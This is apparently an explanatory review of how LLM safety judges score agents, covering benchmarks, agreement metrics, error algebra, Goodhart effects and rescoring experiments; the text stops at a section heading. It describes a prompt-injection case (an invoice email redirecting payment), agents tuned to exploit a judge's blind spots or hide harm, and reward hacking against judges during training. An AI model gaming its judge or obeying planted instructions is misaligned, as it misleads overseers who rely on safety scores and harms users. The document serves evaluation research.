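# How safety-judge rankings change with the judge model and what it is shown, and what they say about real-world safety

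## Safety judges and the two kinds of ranking made from their verdicts

A safety judge is a language model that reads what another AI system produced and labels it safe or unsafe. Researchers use judges because people cannot read everything that a safety test generates. Agent-SafetyBench, a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser), has 2,000 cases, and every new model produces a new record for each of them. The main alternative is a fixed rule, such as a check on whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Rules take little computation and are easy to inspect, but they can miss context. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentAuditor* that the rules in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, can count an agent as unsafe for seeking more information before a risky action, even if the agent never takes the action.

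Safety judges' verdicts are used to make two kinds of leaderboard. One ranks the systems the judge examined, usually by how often the judge flagged them. The other ranks the judges by how well their labels match those of people. Both depend on choices that readers may never see: the language model the judge runs on (its backbone), how much of the record it sees, and how its instructions are worded.

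### From a record to a leaderboard entry

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write a verdict as v = J(π, τ), where J is the judge, π is the policy (the written rules that define a violation), τ is the trajectory (the full record of an agent's run), and v is either safe or unsafe. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, divide the trajectory into a user's request followed by repeated rounds of thought, action and feedback from the environment. Their judge writes an analysis, then gives a label based on it. A chatbot's record is just a prompt and a response, while the record of an agent that operates a computer may consist of screenshots or of an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen.

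In an invented example, a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a caterer. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the invoice, where a line under the total gives a new bank account. The agent changes the payee's details, sends $1,800 and replies that the invoice is paid. The judge's policy requires an agent to confirm any change of payment details with the user. Shown the whole trajectory, the judge writes that the agent acted on an unverified instruction in an email, and returns "unsafe". Shown only the final reply, it would have seen no sign of the violation. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) makes the same point about tests for data leakage, noting that an agent can appear to finish its task and still have mishandled sensitive information.

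Suppose this run was one of 200 by the same agent, each with a similar planted instruction, and the judge flagged 30 of the runs. The agent's harmful-response rate would be 15%, which a benchmark would normally report as an attack success rate because the planted instructions are attacks. A second agent flagged in 22 of its 200 runs would get 11% and rank higher on the leaderboard, and this ranking could be produced without a person reading any of the 400 runs.

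The caterer run can also be used to test judges. Human annotators read it and label it unsafe, and a judge is counted as correct if it also returns "unsafe". The resulting leaderboard ranks the judges, not the agent that sent the money.

The two rankings are easy to confuse because the same models appear in both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two roles: on R-Judge a model labels stored records, whereas on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentHarm it acts as the agent and is scored on what it does. A high rank for GPT-4o on R-Judge means that it recognised risks in records of other agents' runs, which is at best indirect evidence of what it would do if it were operating a mailbox itself. R-Judge blurs this distinction a little by describing the score as a model's "risk awareness" and by calling the recorded behaviour "your actions as an agent" in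 its prompt, although the model under test did not take those actions. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states more explicitly that it tests judges on completed runs and does not measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

The two kinds of ranking are connected because a leaderboard of agents needs a judge, and its makers will want one that scored well. Agent-SafetyBench relies on a single judge, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and reports that it was 91.5% accurate on a random sample. Luo and colleagues checked that judge by hand on all 2,000 cases and found that it tended to label safe runs unsafe and was slightly less accurate than reported. Any such bias directly affects the agents' safety scores.

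### The test sets for judges of agent runs

Three collections of labelled runs recur in this literature. R-Judge is the oldest. The paper describes 569 records, but the released files now hold 571, of which Wang and colleagues count 301 unsafe and 270 benign. The records are short, averaging 2.6 rounds and 206 words, and cover 27 scenarios such as home automation, banking and social media. In 414 of the original 569, an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. The other 155 involve no attacker; in these, the agent might, for example, switch off the security cameras when a user asks it to turn off the electrical devices. The safe records are near misses, in which the agent could have caused harm but did not. Yuan and colleagues score each judge's labels against the annotators' labels and also have GPT-4 grade the judge's written analysis. On 50 unsafe records, GPT-4's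 grades correlated at 0.91 with human graders'.

Luo and colleagues built ASSEBench by running three models from 2024 and early 2025 through four existing agent benchmarks and having five experts sort and label the results. It has 2,293 records, 817 on security (deliberate attacks on the agent) and 1,476 on safety (harm from the agent's own failures). Some of the safety records had no clear answer, so the experts labelled these twice. Under the strict standard, an ambiguous record is unsafe if any plausible reading leads to harm. Under the lenient standard, it is safe unless it shows clear and direct evidence of significant harm. In one example, a user wants to get round a website's filter on pirated films, and the agent declines to give links but explains what a VPN does. This record is labelled unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one. Of the 1,476 safety records,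 835 are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one, so the label depends on the standard for at least 260 records, or 18% of the subset.

ATBench is newer and harder. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns and almost 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario, and in some runs they planted a risk early that takes effect only several turns later. Five reviewers then checked all 1,000 runs and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels.

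Li and colleagues convert every ATBench run into one format and give each judge the same text. This is sensible for comparing judges, but we can't tell from ATBench scores whether a judge would reach a different verdict from screenshots, a shortened log or the final reply alone. The judges' instructions do differ, because general-purpose models share one prompt while most guard models (judges specially trained to moderate content) keep the prompts that came with them. Llama Guard and Qwen3-Guard are prompted to judge only the last message, and Qwen3-Guard flagged just 0.4% of the unsafe runs. The prompt probably accounts for some of that failure, but the published scores don't separate its effect from the model's.

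All three collections label whole runs. TS-Bench, one of the test sets in *StepGuard* (2026), is closer to the task of a judge that has to stop an agent in time. The judge sees the available tools, the history so far and one proposed tool call, and has to say whether that call would be safe.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Most scores for judges come from four counts. With "unsafe" as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is an unsafe run that the judge flags and a false negative (FN) an unsafe run that it passes. A false positive (FP) is a safe run that it flags, and a true negative (TN) a safe run that it passes. Then:

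- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of safe runs that it passes.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- Accuracy, or raw agreement = (TP + TN) / all runs.

The choice among these measures can change which judge ranks first. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini-3-Flash by F1 (76.7% against 74.9%), but Gemini-3-Flash leads by accuracy (76.4% against 73.7%). The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 caught more of the unsafe runs (87% against 71%) but passed fewer of the safe ones (about 60% against 82%). F1 has no term for true negatives, so it gives no direct credit for passing safe runs. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge. Luo and colleagues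 defend an emphasis on recall because a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a monitor whose alarms people check, but less so for a leaderboard of agents, where every false alarm counts against the agent.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers, either a judge and a person or two judges, agree beyond what chance would produce. *Beyond kappa*, a paper on diagnostic ratings, describes the two quantities used to calculate it. Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of cases on which the labels match. Expected agreement, p_e, is the share that would match if each labeller kept its overall rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

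Suppose, in an invented case, that a judge and a human annotator label the same 1,000 runs, and that the annotator finds only 20 of them unsafe:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 16 | 96 | 112 |
| Judge: safe | 4 | 884 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 16 + 884 = 900 runs, so raw agreement is 90%. Expected agreement is 0.112 × 0.020 + 0.888 × 0.980 = 0.872, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.872) / (1 − 0.872), or about 0.22. Raw agreement is high mostly because safe runs are common. A judge that passed every run without reading it would reach 98% agreement with a kappa of zero.

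But the low kappa does not prove that the judge is poor. Its recall is 80% and its specificity 90%. If the judge had the same two rates on a test set that was half unsafe, raw agreement would fall to 85%, but kappa would rise to 0.70 and precision would go from 14% to 89%. Statisticians have long known this as the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome dominates or a labeller strongly favours one label. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* raises a more basic objection. Kappa's correction for chance is calculated as if labellers always guessed, which nobody does, so it leaves out the agreement that comes from both labellers being competent. Kappas for safety judges are therefore not comparable between two test sets unless the share of unsafe runs is similar, and they should be reported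 with recall and specificity.

Rank correlation compares whole orderings instead of single verdicts. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the positions that two leaderboards give to the same models. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that the leaderboards order alike minus the share they order differently. Both range from −1 to +1, and neither gives extra weight to the top positions. If two leaderboards of five models differ only in swapping first and second place, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8. These values suggest close agreement, but a buyer who wanted the safest model would choose a different one from each leaderboard.

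### Agreement, correctness and transfer

These measures can be used to answer three different questions, and much of the confusion about judge reliability comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

Agreement between judges is the easiest to measure because it requires no human labels. But high agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because two judges may share a backbone or much of their training data and so can be wrong about the same runs.

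Measuring a judge's accuracy requires human labels, and therefore a decision about what counts as correct. That decision seems fairly firm for clear cases. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a single human annotator matched R-Judge's labels 95.7% of the time on average. For ambiguous cases, the decision can change how the judges rank. Against ASSEBench's strict labels, Claude-3.5-sonnet had an accuracy of 83.5% and GPT-4.1 had 78.2%. Against the lenient labels, Claude-3.5-sonnet fell to 74.1% and GPT-4.1 rose to 90.0%. The runs and the prompt were the same both times, so which model is the better judge depends on how cautious a judge ought to be.

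The third question is whether a judge that is accurate on a test set will also be accurate in use. Accuracy can change a lot even between test sets. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's accuracy was 90.8% on R-Judge and 69.0% on ATBench. AgentDoG, a small judge trained on agent trajectories, scored 91.8% and 64.0%, so it was narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2 on R-Judge and clearly behind on ATBench. The change from test sets to real traffic is probably larger, since about half the runs in both sets are unsafe and few deployments will have a similar share.

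Li and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. They trained a small model on 2,000 more synthetic runs from the ATBench generator, and its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They take this as a sign that the synthetic runs carry over to real ones. But R-Judge represents real use poorly. Yuan and colleagues found visible risks too rare in working agent applications to collect, so they took most of its records from earlier safety benchmarks, including one in which GPT-4 simulated the tools.

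## Theory: when judge errors change a ranking, and how selection widens the gap

A safety judge can make many mistakes and still rank agents in the right order. The ranking depends less on how often the judge errs than on whether it errs equally often on every agent. The algebra for this comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and wrongly flags some healthy people.

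### The error equation

Let p be a target model's true harmful rate, the share of its runs that really are unsafe, and let q be the rate the judge reports. The judge flags a fraction r of the unsafe runs (its recall) and a fraction f of the safe ones (its false-positive rate, or 1 minus specificity). Adding the two kinds of flag gives

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* needs only the law of total probability, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies the same equation to language-model judges. Rearranging it gives q = f + (r − f) × p, a straight line in p. If the judge has the same r and f on two target models, A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the first term:

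q(B) − q(A) = (r − f) × (p(B) − p(A))

As long as the judge's recall r exceeds its false-positive rate f, the model with the lower true rate also gets the lower measured rate, so a leaderboard of any size keeps its true order. Each measured gap between models is the true gap multiplied by r − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. If r equals f, the judge flags safe and unsafe runs at the same rate and gives every model the same score. If r is below f, the ranking reverses.

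Suppose agent A's true rate is 10% and agent B's is 14%, and the judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 on both. A's measured rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%, and B's is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.02 × 0.86 = 14.3%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.5, but A still ranks ahead of B.

Chance can still swap the two agents. With 200 independent runs per agent, the standard error of the measured gap is about 3.3 points, and B would come out ahead roughly 14% of the time, compared with 11% if the judge never erred. A weaker judge makes a swap more likely because it narrows the gap without reducing the noise. More runs make a swap less likely, but for a 95% chance of the right order, each agent needs about 360 runs with a perfect judge, 480 with the judge above, and 3,900 with a judge whose recall is 0.6 and whose false-positive rate is 0.2.

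### How a ranking reverses

When a reversal comes from the judge having different error rates on the two agents, increasing the number of runs from 200 to 10,000 only makes the wrong order look more certain. Suppose A often describes the risks it considered and rejected, and the judge mistakes some of these passages for harmful intent. Its false-positive rate on A rises to 0.10, while everything else stays the same. A's measured rate is now 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%, and A falls behind B.

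| Judge's errors | A measures (true rate 10%) | B measures (true rate 14%) | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.9, false-positive rate 0.02 on both | 10.8% | 14.3% | A |
| As above, but false-positive rate 0.10 on A | 18.0% | 14.3% | B |
| As in the first row, but recall 0.6 on B | 10.8% | 10.1% | B |

In the last row, B's harmful actions are harder to spot, which can also reverse the ranking, but only with a much bigger difference. B overtakes A once the false-positive rate on A rises about 4 points, to above 0.059, whereas recall on B has to fall 25 points, to below 0.65. The false-positive rate applies to the safe runs, which are 86% to 90% of the total here, and recall applies only to the rest. So when most runs are safe, a small difference in the false-positive rate affects the ranking more than the same difference in recall. This is a problem for anyone who chose the judge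 by F1, which leaves out true negatives.

It also means that a more accurate judge can produce a worse leaderboard. The judge in the second row labels 90% of A's runs and 97% of B's correctly, yet puts A and B in the wrong order. The weak judge, with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, is right on about 78% of runs but ranks them correctly if it sees enough runs.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the general condition for a reversal. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's index, plus a term for how much the judge's errors differ between the two models. The ranking reverses only if this second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. With A as the baseline in the example, Youden's index is 0.80 and the first term is 3.2 points. The difference in false alarms contributes −0.08 × 0.86, or −6.9 points, which leaves B 3.7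 points ahead. Close competitors are the most vulnerable to a reversal, because the difference in errors can be large even when the true gap is small.

The judge's error rates can differ between agents even if its verdicts don't depend on which agent produced a run. Suppose A's unsafe runs are all payments to the wrong account and B's are all quiet leaks of private data. The judge catches 95% of the wrong payments and half of the leaks. With a false-positive rate of 0.02, A's measured unsafe rate is 11.3% and B's is 8.7%. The judge would treat the same failure identically in either agent, but the order reverses because the agents fail at different things. Li separates this task-mix effect from agent-specific errors because an audit that compares agents only on matching failures would miss it.

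Li tested whether judges' errors depend on which agent did the work, using coding agents, whose work a test suite can check, and customer-service agents, scored by the final state of a database. Three judge models assessed patches from 35 public coding submissions on 250 software issues, and four assessed conversations by two customer-service agents. Every judge's errors depended on the agent, even among runs on the same task with the same outcome. When three judges were tested on 20 pairs of related agent versions, 32 of the 60 comparisons showed a detectable difference in error. In the customer-service data, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignores. Whether the judge or the scoring was wrong depends on whether that habit should count.

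The coding judges also accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, and Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a second agent system. These judges assessed success, not safety, and test suites are sometimes wrong too. But if the pattern carries over to safety, judges would miss more of the harm done by the most capable agents, making those agents look safer on a leaderboard than they are.

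Fiedler found an even larger difference on biology questions. One judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Error rates measured on one model are therefore a poor basis for correcting another model's score. On the biology questions, such a correction put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

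### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law applies only when someone selects or optimises on a measure, so these errors alone are not an instance of it.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. He was discussing monetary policy. In a recollection reposted by a central-banking blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he explains that predictive relationships had broken down most severely for the quantities chosen as targets, and that he meant the remark as a throwaway joke. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

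*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimisation can make the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, which it calls Goodhart effects. Here the goal is safe behaviour and the proxy is a low flag rate from a judge.

In the regressional case, a buyer who picks the agent with the lowest flag rate is selecting partly for safety and partly for errors that happened to favour that agent. The winner is probably safer than average but less safe than its score implies. Any inexact measure has this problem, so better judging can reduce it but not remove it.

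**Extremal.** Selection can push towards cases unlike those in which people checked the measure. Suppose testers validated a judge on runs of five to twenty steps, where a lower flag rate went with less harm. A developer who searches widely for the lowest flag rate may end up with an agent whose runs last 500 steps. The judge can't read runs that long in full, and most of the harm could fall in the part of the log that gets cut off. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

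**Causal.** Suppose careful agents both ask before making a payment and end with a note listing the checks they made. The note would then be a fair sign of safety. If a developer noticed this and instructed every agent to end with such a note, the judge might flag fewer runs even though the agents paid the same fraudulent invoices as before. The developer would have changed the score without selecting among candidates or changing how the agents handle payments.

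The **adversarial** variant involves a second party with its own aims. A vendor that knows which judge a buyer relies on can tune its product to that judge's blind spots. The vendor with the lowest flag rate may then be the one that worked hardest to lower it. Manheim and Garrabrant put the "cobra effect" in this category, named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

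The four often occur together but need different remedies. Testing the winner again on fresh runs would expose a lucky score but would do nothing about the closing note.

### Choosing the top scorer

To illustrate the regressional case, suppose 20 agents are ranked by safety score (higher is better), and each score is the agent's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over the average agent is 1.87 × √2 = 2.64. Because quality and noise have equal variance, each accounts on average for half of that lead, or about 1.32.

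*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a more general version of this result for high scores, which also covers noise correlated with quality. When noise and quality are independent, the share of the lead that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. If noise and quality have equal variance, that share is half. Reducing the noise variance to a quarter of the quality variance would raise it to 80%.

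Suppose 20 agents have an average harmful rate of 12%, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is about the sampling error from 200 runs. Even if the judge made no errors, the agent with the lowest measured rate would on average score about 6%, then about 9% in a second batch of runs. It would still be the best choice on the available evidence, but a buyer who took the 6% at face value would expect a third less harm than the agent really causes.

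A second batch removes only the error due to luck. If the judge is consistently lenient towards the winner's style, its result will be 6% again. Detecting this bias requires human labels or another judge whose errors are independent of the first one's.

The gap between score and quality also widens as the pool grows. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the standard result that, for a large number N of candidates, the winner's expected lead over the average score grows in proportion to √(2 ln N). The share of that lead that reflects real quality is fixed, and equals the squared correlation between score and quality. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, that share is half. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 then raises the expected lead from 2.64 to 4.58, and the noise in it from 1.32 to 2.29. Leaderboards seldom list 1,000 agents, but developers may compare hundreds of prompts and checkpoints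 before they submit one. An attacker who samples many responses and keeps those that the judge wrongly passes also selects for judge errors.

How well a judge picks the best candidate depends on how its scores correlate with the reference labels among the candidates being compared, and this correlation can be much lower than the one used to validate the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts for quality. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to one prompt. Picking the top-scored response achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random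 choice. The judge also gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two candidates at a time, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable check for comparing whole models across many prompts. But a safety judge may look accurate because some scenarios are plainly dangerous and others plainly harmless, and still be poor at deciding which of two agents behaved worse in the same scenario.

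So far selection has only been wasteful, because the winner is still better than average when errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur compared with very high true quality. With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, the correlation can become negative, and choosing a higher score then means choosing a worse candidate. They call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that even when score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive.

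Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality and construct a case in which optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. In their example, large errors tend to occur where true quality is low. The same pattern seems plausible for safety judges, since an agent that conceals what it does would have both a high rate of harm and a large error in its favour.

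These results describe limits, and a harmful rate can't go below zero, so they don't apply exactly here. The practical point still holds in a small pool. Suppose one agent in a hundred writes its logs in a format that makes the judge pass nearly everything. Such an agent will probably rank first in any pool that includes it, whatever its true harmful rate. A pool of 20 agents has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a pool of 200 has an 87% chance.

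### Training against the judge

Training a model against a judge applies far more selection pressure than using the judge to choose between finished agents. Developers use the judge's verdicts as a reward (a score that training increases), so the model shifts towards whatever the judge passes, including behaviour that was once too rare to appear in any test of the judge.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can give three responses to a prompt. Two are ordinary, each with a probability of 49%. Their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6, and their rewards are 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its reward to 0.64. Reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 over the model's normal output, so the reward would look very good in a validation study,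 even though it is highest for the least acceptable response.

Sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, which developers call best-of-n, gives these averages:

| Responses sampled | Average reward | Average true acceptability | Chance of choosing the worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

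A little selection helps because it favours good ordinary responses over mediocre ones. By 20 samples the benefit is gone, and by 100 the result is much worse than with no selection, even though the average reward rises at every step.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. It may rise and then fall, as in the table, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Optimising against an imperfect judge therefore does not always reduce true quality, and where it does, there is often a best point to stop. Their method for finding that point needs examples with both proxy and true scores. For a safety judge, this would mean collecting trusted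 labels on the model's own outputs, which developers use judges to avoid.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that if a proxy carries only limited information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will bring about catastrophe. Its second result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law, is that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same proxy to do better than the status quo. Neither result identifies the level of capability at which this danger begins for any actual judge, and a few thousand training steps fall far short of full maximisation. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge that was safe to train one generation of models against will be safe for the next. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out deliberate manipulation of the proxy because models at the time were too weak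 for it, and advised caution in extrapolating its results to stronger models.

In recent experiments, the reward has quickly diverged from the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy built from surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this was a weak Goodhart effect, meaning the training was useless but not harmful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure with a language-model judge, although a good safety judge should take longer to exploit than a proxy made of surface features. The optimiser learned to exploit the judge's sensitivity to certain keywords without being directed to it, because copying the right words was an easier way to score than doing the task precisely.

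Training of this kind can also produce the unequal errors that reverse a ranking. If agent B's developer trains it against the leaderboard's judge, B might do as much harm as before, with a true rate of 14%, but in ways the judge is worse at recognising. If recall on B drops from 0.9 to 0.5, its measured rate falls from 14.3% to 8.7%, which puts it ahead of A at 10.8%. Re-testing the judge on a fixed set of labelled runs would not reveal the problem because, as Li points out, such a check can detect a change in the judge but not a change in its errors that comes from new outputs.

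The same effects can distort leaderboards of judges. If a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best will score about 83% on R-Judge's 571 records by chance. Real prompts share a backbone and tend to fail on the same records, so the inflation should be smaller, but a smaller test set makes it larger. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was tuned on ten cases and came to fit those cases better than it fitted human judgement in general.

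## Experiments that change only the judge model

A new judge can change every score on a leaderboard without changing the order if its errors affect all target models equally. The direct way to check whether the order changes is to store the target models' outputs, have both judges label them under the same instructions, and compare the two leaderboards. Because the target models run only once, any difference comes from the change of judge or from a judge's own run-to-run variation.

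### Small shifts under strict scoring

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested models that choose a robot's next move from camera images. Each task gives the model an instruction with either one image (1,092 snapshot tasks) or a sequence of images (540 trajectory tasks). The model picks a response mode, such as proceeding, refusing or asking a question, then names the hazard and proposes an action. A fixed rule checks the mode against a reference answer, and a judge assesses the rest. The score is the share of tasks that pass every check, so higher is better. GPT-5 is the usual judge, and two other judges rescored the stored responses of five models. On the snapshot tasks, the scores were:

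| Target model | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Gemini-3.7-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 56.1% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 51.5% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.3% | 49.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 36.4% | 38.1% |

No score moved by more than 1.5 points on either set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the order of all five models on both sets. Gemini-3.7-Flash kept the trajectory order but rearranged the three middle models on snapshots, where they had been within 1.9 points of one another. EmbodiSafety-4B, which the benchmark's makers trained, fell from second to fourth there. A score near 50% on 1,092 tasks has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the original order of those three models was already uncertain.

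Part of this stability comes from the scoring scheme. The judge scores only responses that passed the mode check, and the rest count as failures whichever judge is used. Claude-Opus-5.5 chose the wrong mode on 27% of snapshot tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B on more than half. The judge also has a reference answer to compare each response against. In addition, the replacement judges usually agreed with people. Cui and colleagues had tested five candidates on 300 snapshot responses labelled by people, and the three judges in the table matched the human labels on 90% to 94% of them. They left the two weaker candidates, at 85% and 87%, out of the rescoring.

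The five rescored models also did not include either runner-up. Claude-Opus-5.5 led GPT-6-astra by 0.3 points on snapshots and GPT-5.5 by 0.6 points on trajectories. It kept first place in the rescoring, but only against models that were at least 3.9 points behind. A lead of 0.3 points could easily disappear when individual scores move by a point or more.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, also found broadly stable results across judges, again with wide gaps between models. They ran 12 agents through 1,072 simulated tasks in which an attacker applies pressure over up to four turns. Four judges (GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick) labelled the runs, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of them. Averaged over the judges, two Claude models had attack success rates below 10%, five models were clustered around 50%, and three were above 70%.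 A competent judge seems very unlikely to swap the top and bottom groups, but the order of the five models in the middle is much less certain.

### A 25-point shift that barely changed the order

One explanation that fits these results is that the ranking stays the same when target models differ by more than the shift a new judge causes. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to test this. It evaluates 15 models that can both read and produce text and images, and reports separate results for three judges: Gemini-2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

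They conclude that any one of the three judges would be a reliable evaluator, mainly because each judge's risk ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.949 or more. But those correlations rest on only 20 averages, one for each pairing of a task with one of three target systems (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and Qwen, which combines separate image and text models). On the six tasks that all three systems support, their average human ratings were about 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 3. A judge could correlate highly with people just by telling the three systems apart. Within Qwen's six averages, which all lie between 1.87 and 2.14, the correlation between GPT-5 Nano and the human annotators is about 0.02. Six averages in such a narrow range are weak evidence about the judge, but they show how much of the overall correlation comes from differences between the target systems.

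The results for all 15 models are a harder test. Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-5 Nano had these effects on two of the seven tasks:

| | Text-to-text | Multi-turn image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 13 | 10 |
| Average change in attack success rate | +24.8 points | +20.1 points |
| Range of changes | +10.2 to +30.0 | −2.8 to +36.8 |
| Pairs of models that swapped order | 7 of 78 | 9 of 45 |
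| Widest original gap among swapped pairs | 3.5 points | 31.9 points |

Switching the judge from Gemini to GPT-5 Nano changed the average attack success rate more in text-to-text than in image editing, but it changed the ranking less. In text-to-text, the average rose from 31.5% to 56.3%, yet the three safest and the two least safe models kept their exact positions, which they also held under the Qwen judge. In image editing, SEED-X's rate rose from 2.2% to 39.0%, while GPT-5's fell from 34.1% to 31.3%. As a result, SEED-X dropped from safest of the ten models to fourth, and GPT-5 moved up from seventh to third.

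The error equation implies that a shift shared by all models can't change their ranking, however large it is. Two models swap places only when the new judge raises the lower model's rate more than the other's, by a margin larger than the original gap. The changes for SEED-X and GPT-5 differed by 39.6 points, more than their original gap of 31.9 points, so they swapped. In text-to-text, 12 of the 13 changes were between 22 and 30 points, so only models whose original rates were close could swap.

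Refusals may explain some of the unequal changes in image editing. Seven of the nine swaps there were between an open-weight model and either GPT-5 or Gemini-2.5, the only commercial models with refusal mechanisms in the comparison. Lee and colleagues automatically count a refusal as safe, so changing the judge doesn't affect that part of a model's score. They found no working refusals in the open-weight models, so the judge scores every output from those models. They also suspect that open-weight models often misunderstand complex editing requests and produce something arbitrary, which would leave the judge with many borderline images. Refusals can't be the full explanation, though, since Gemini-2.5's rate in text-to-text rose by 29.7 points, about as much as the open-weight models' rates did.

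It is therefore useful for a benchmark's makers to know how much the score change varies across target models. They can estimate this by having a second judge rescore a sample of outputs from every model, including models with similar scores. The average change, or the correlation over a few models with widely separated scores, would have missed the problem in image editing.

### A judge that did not open the evidence

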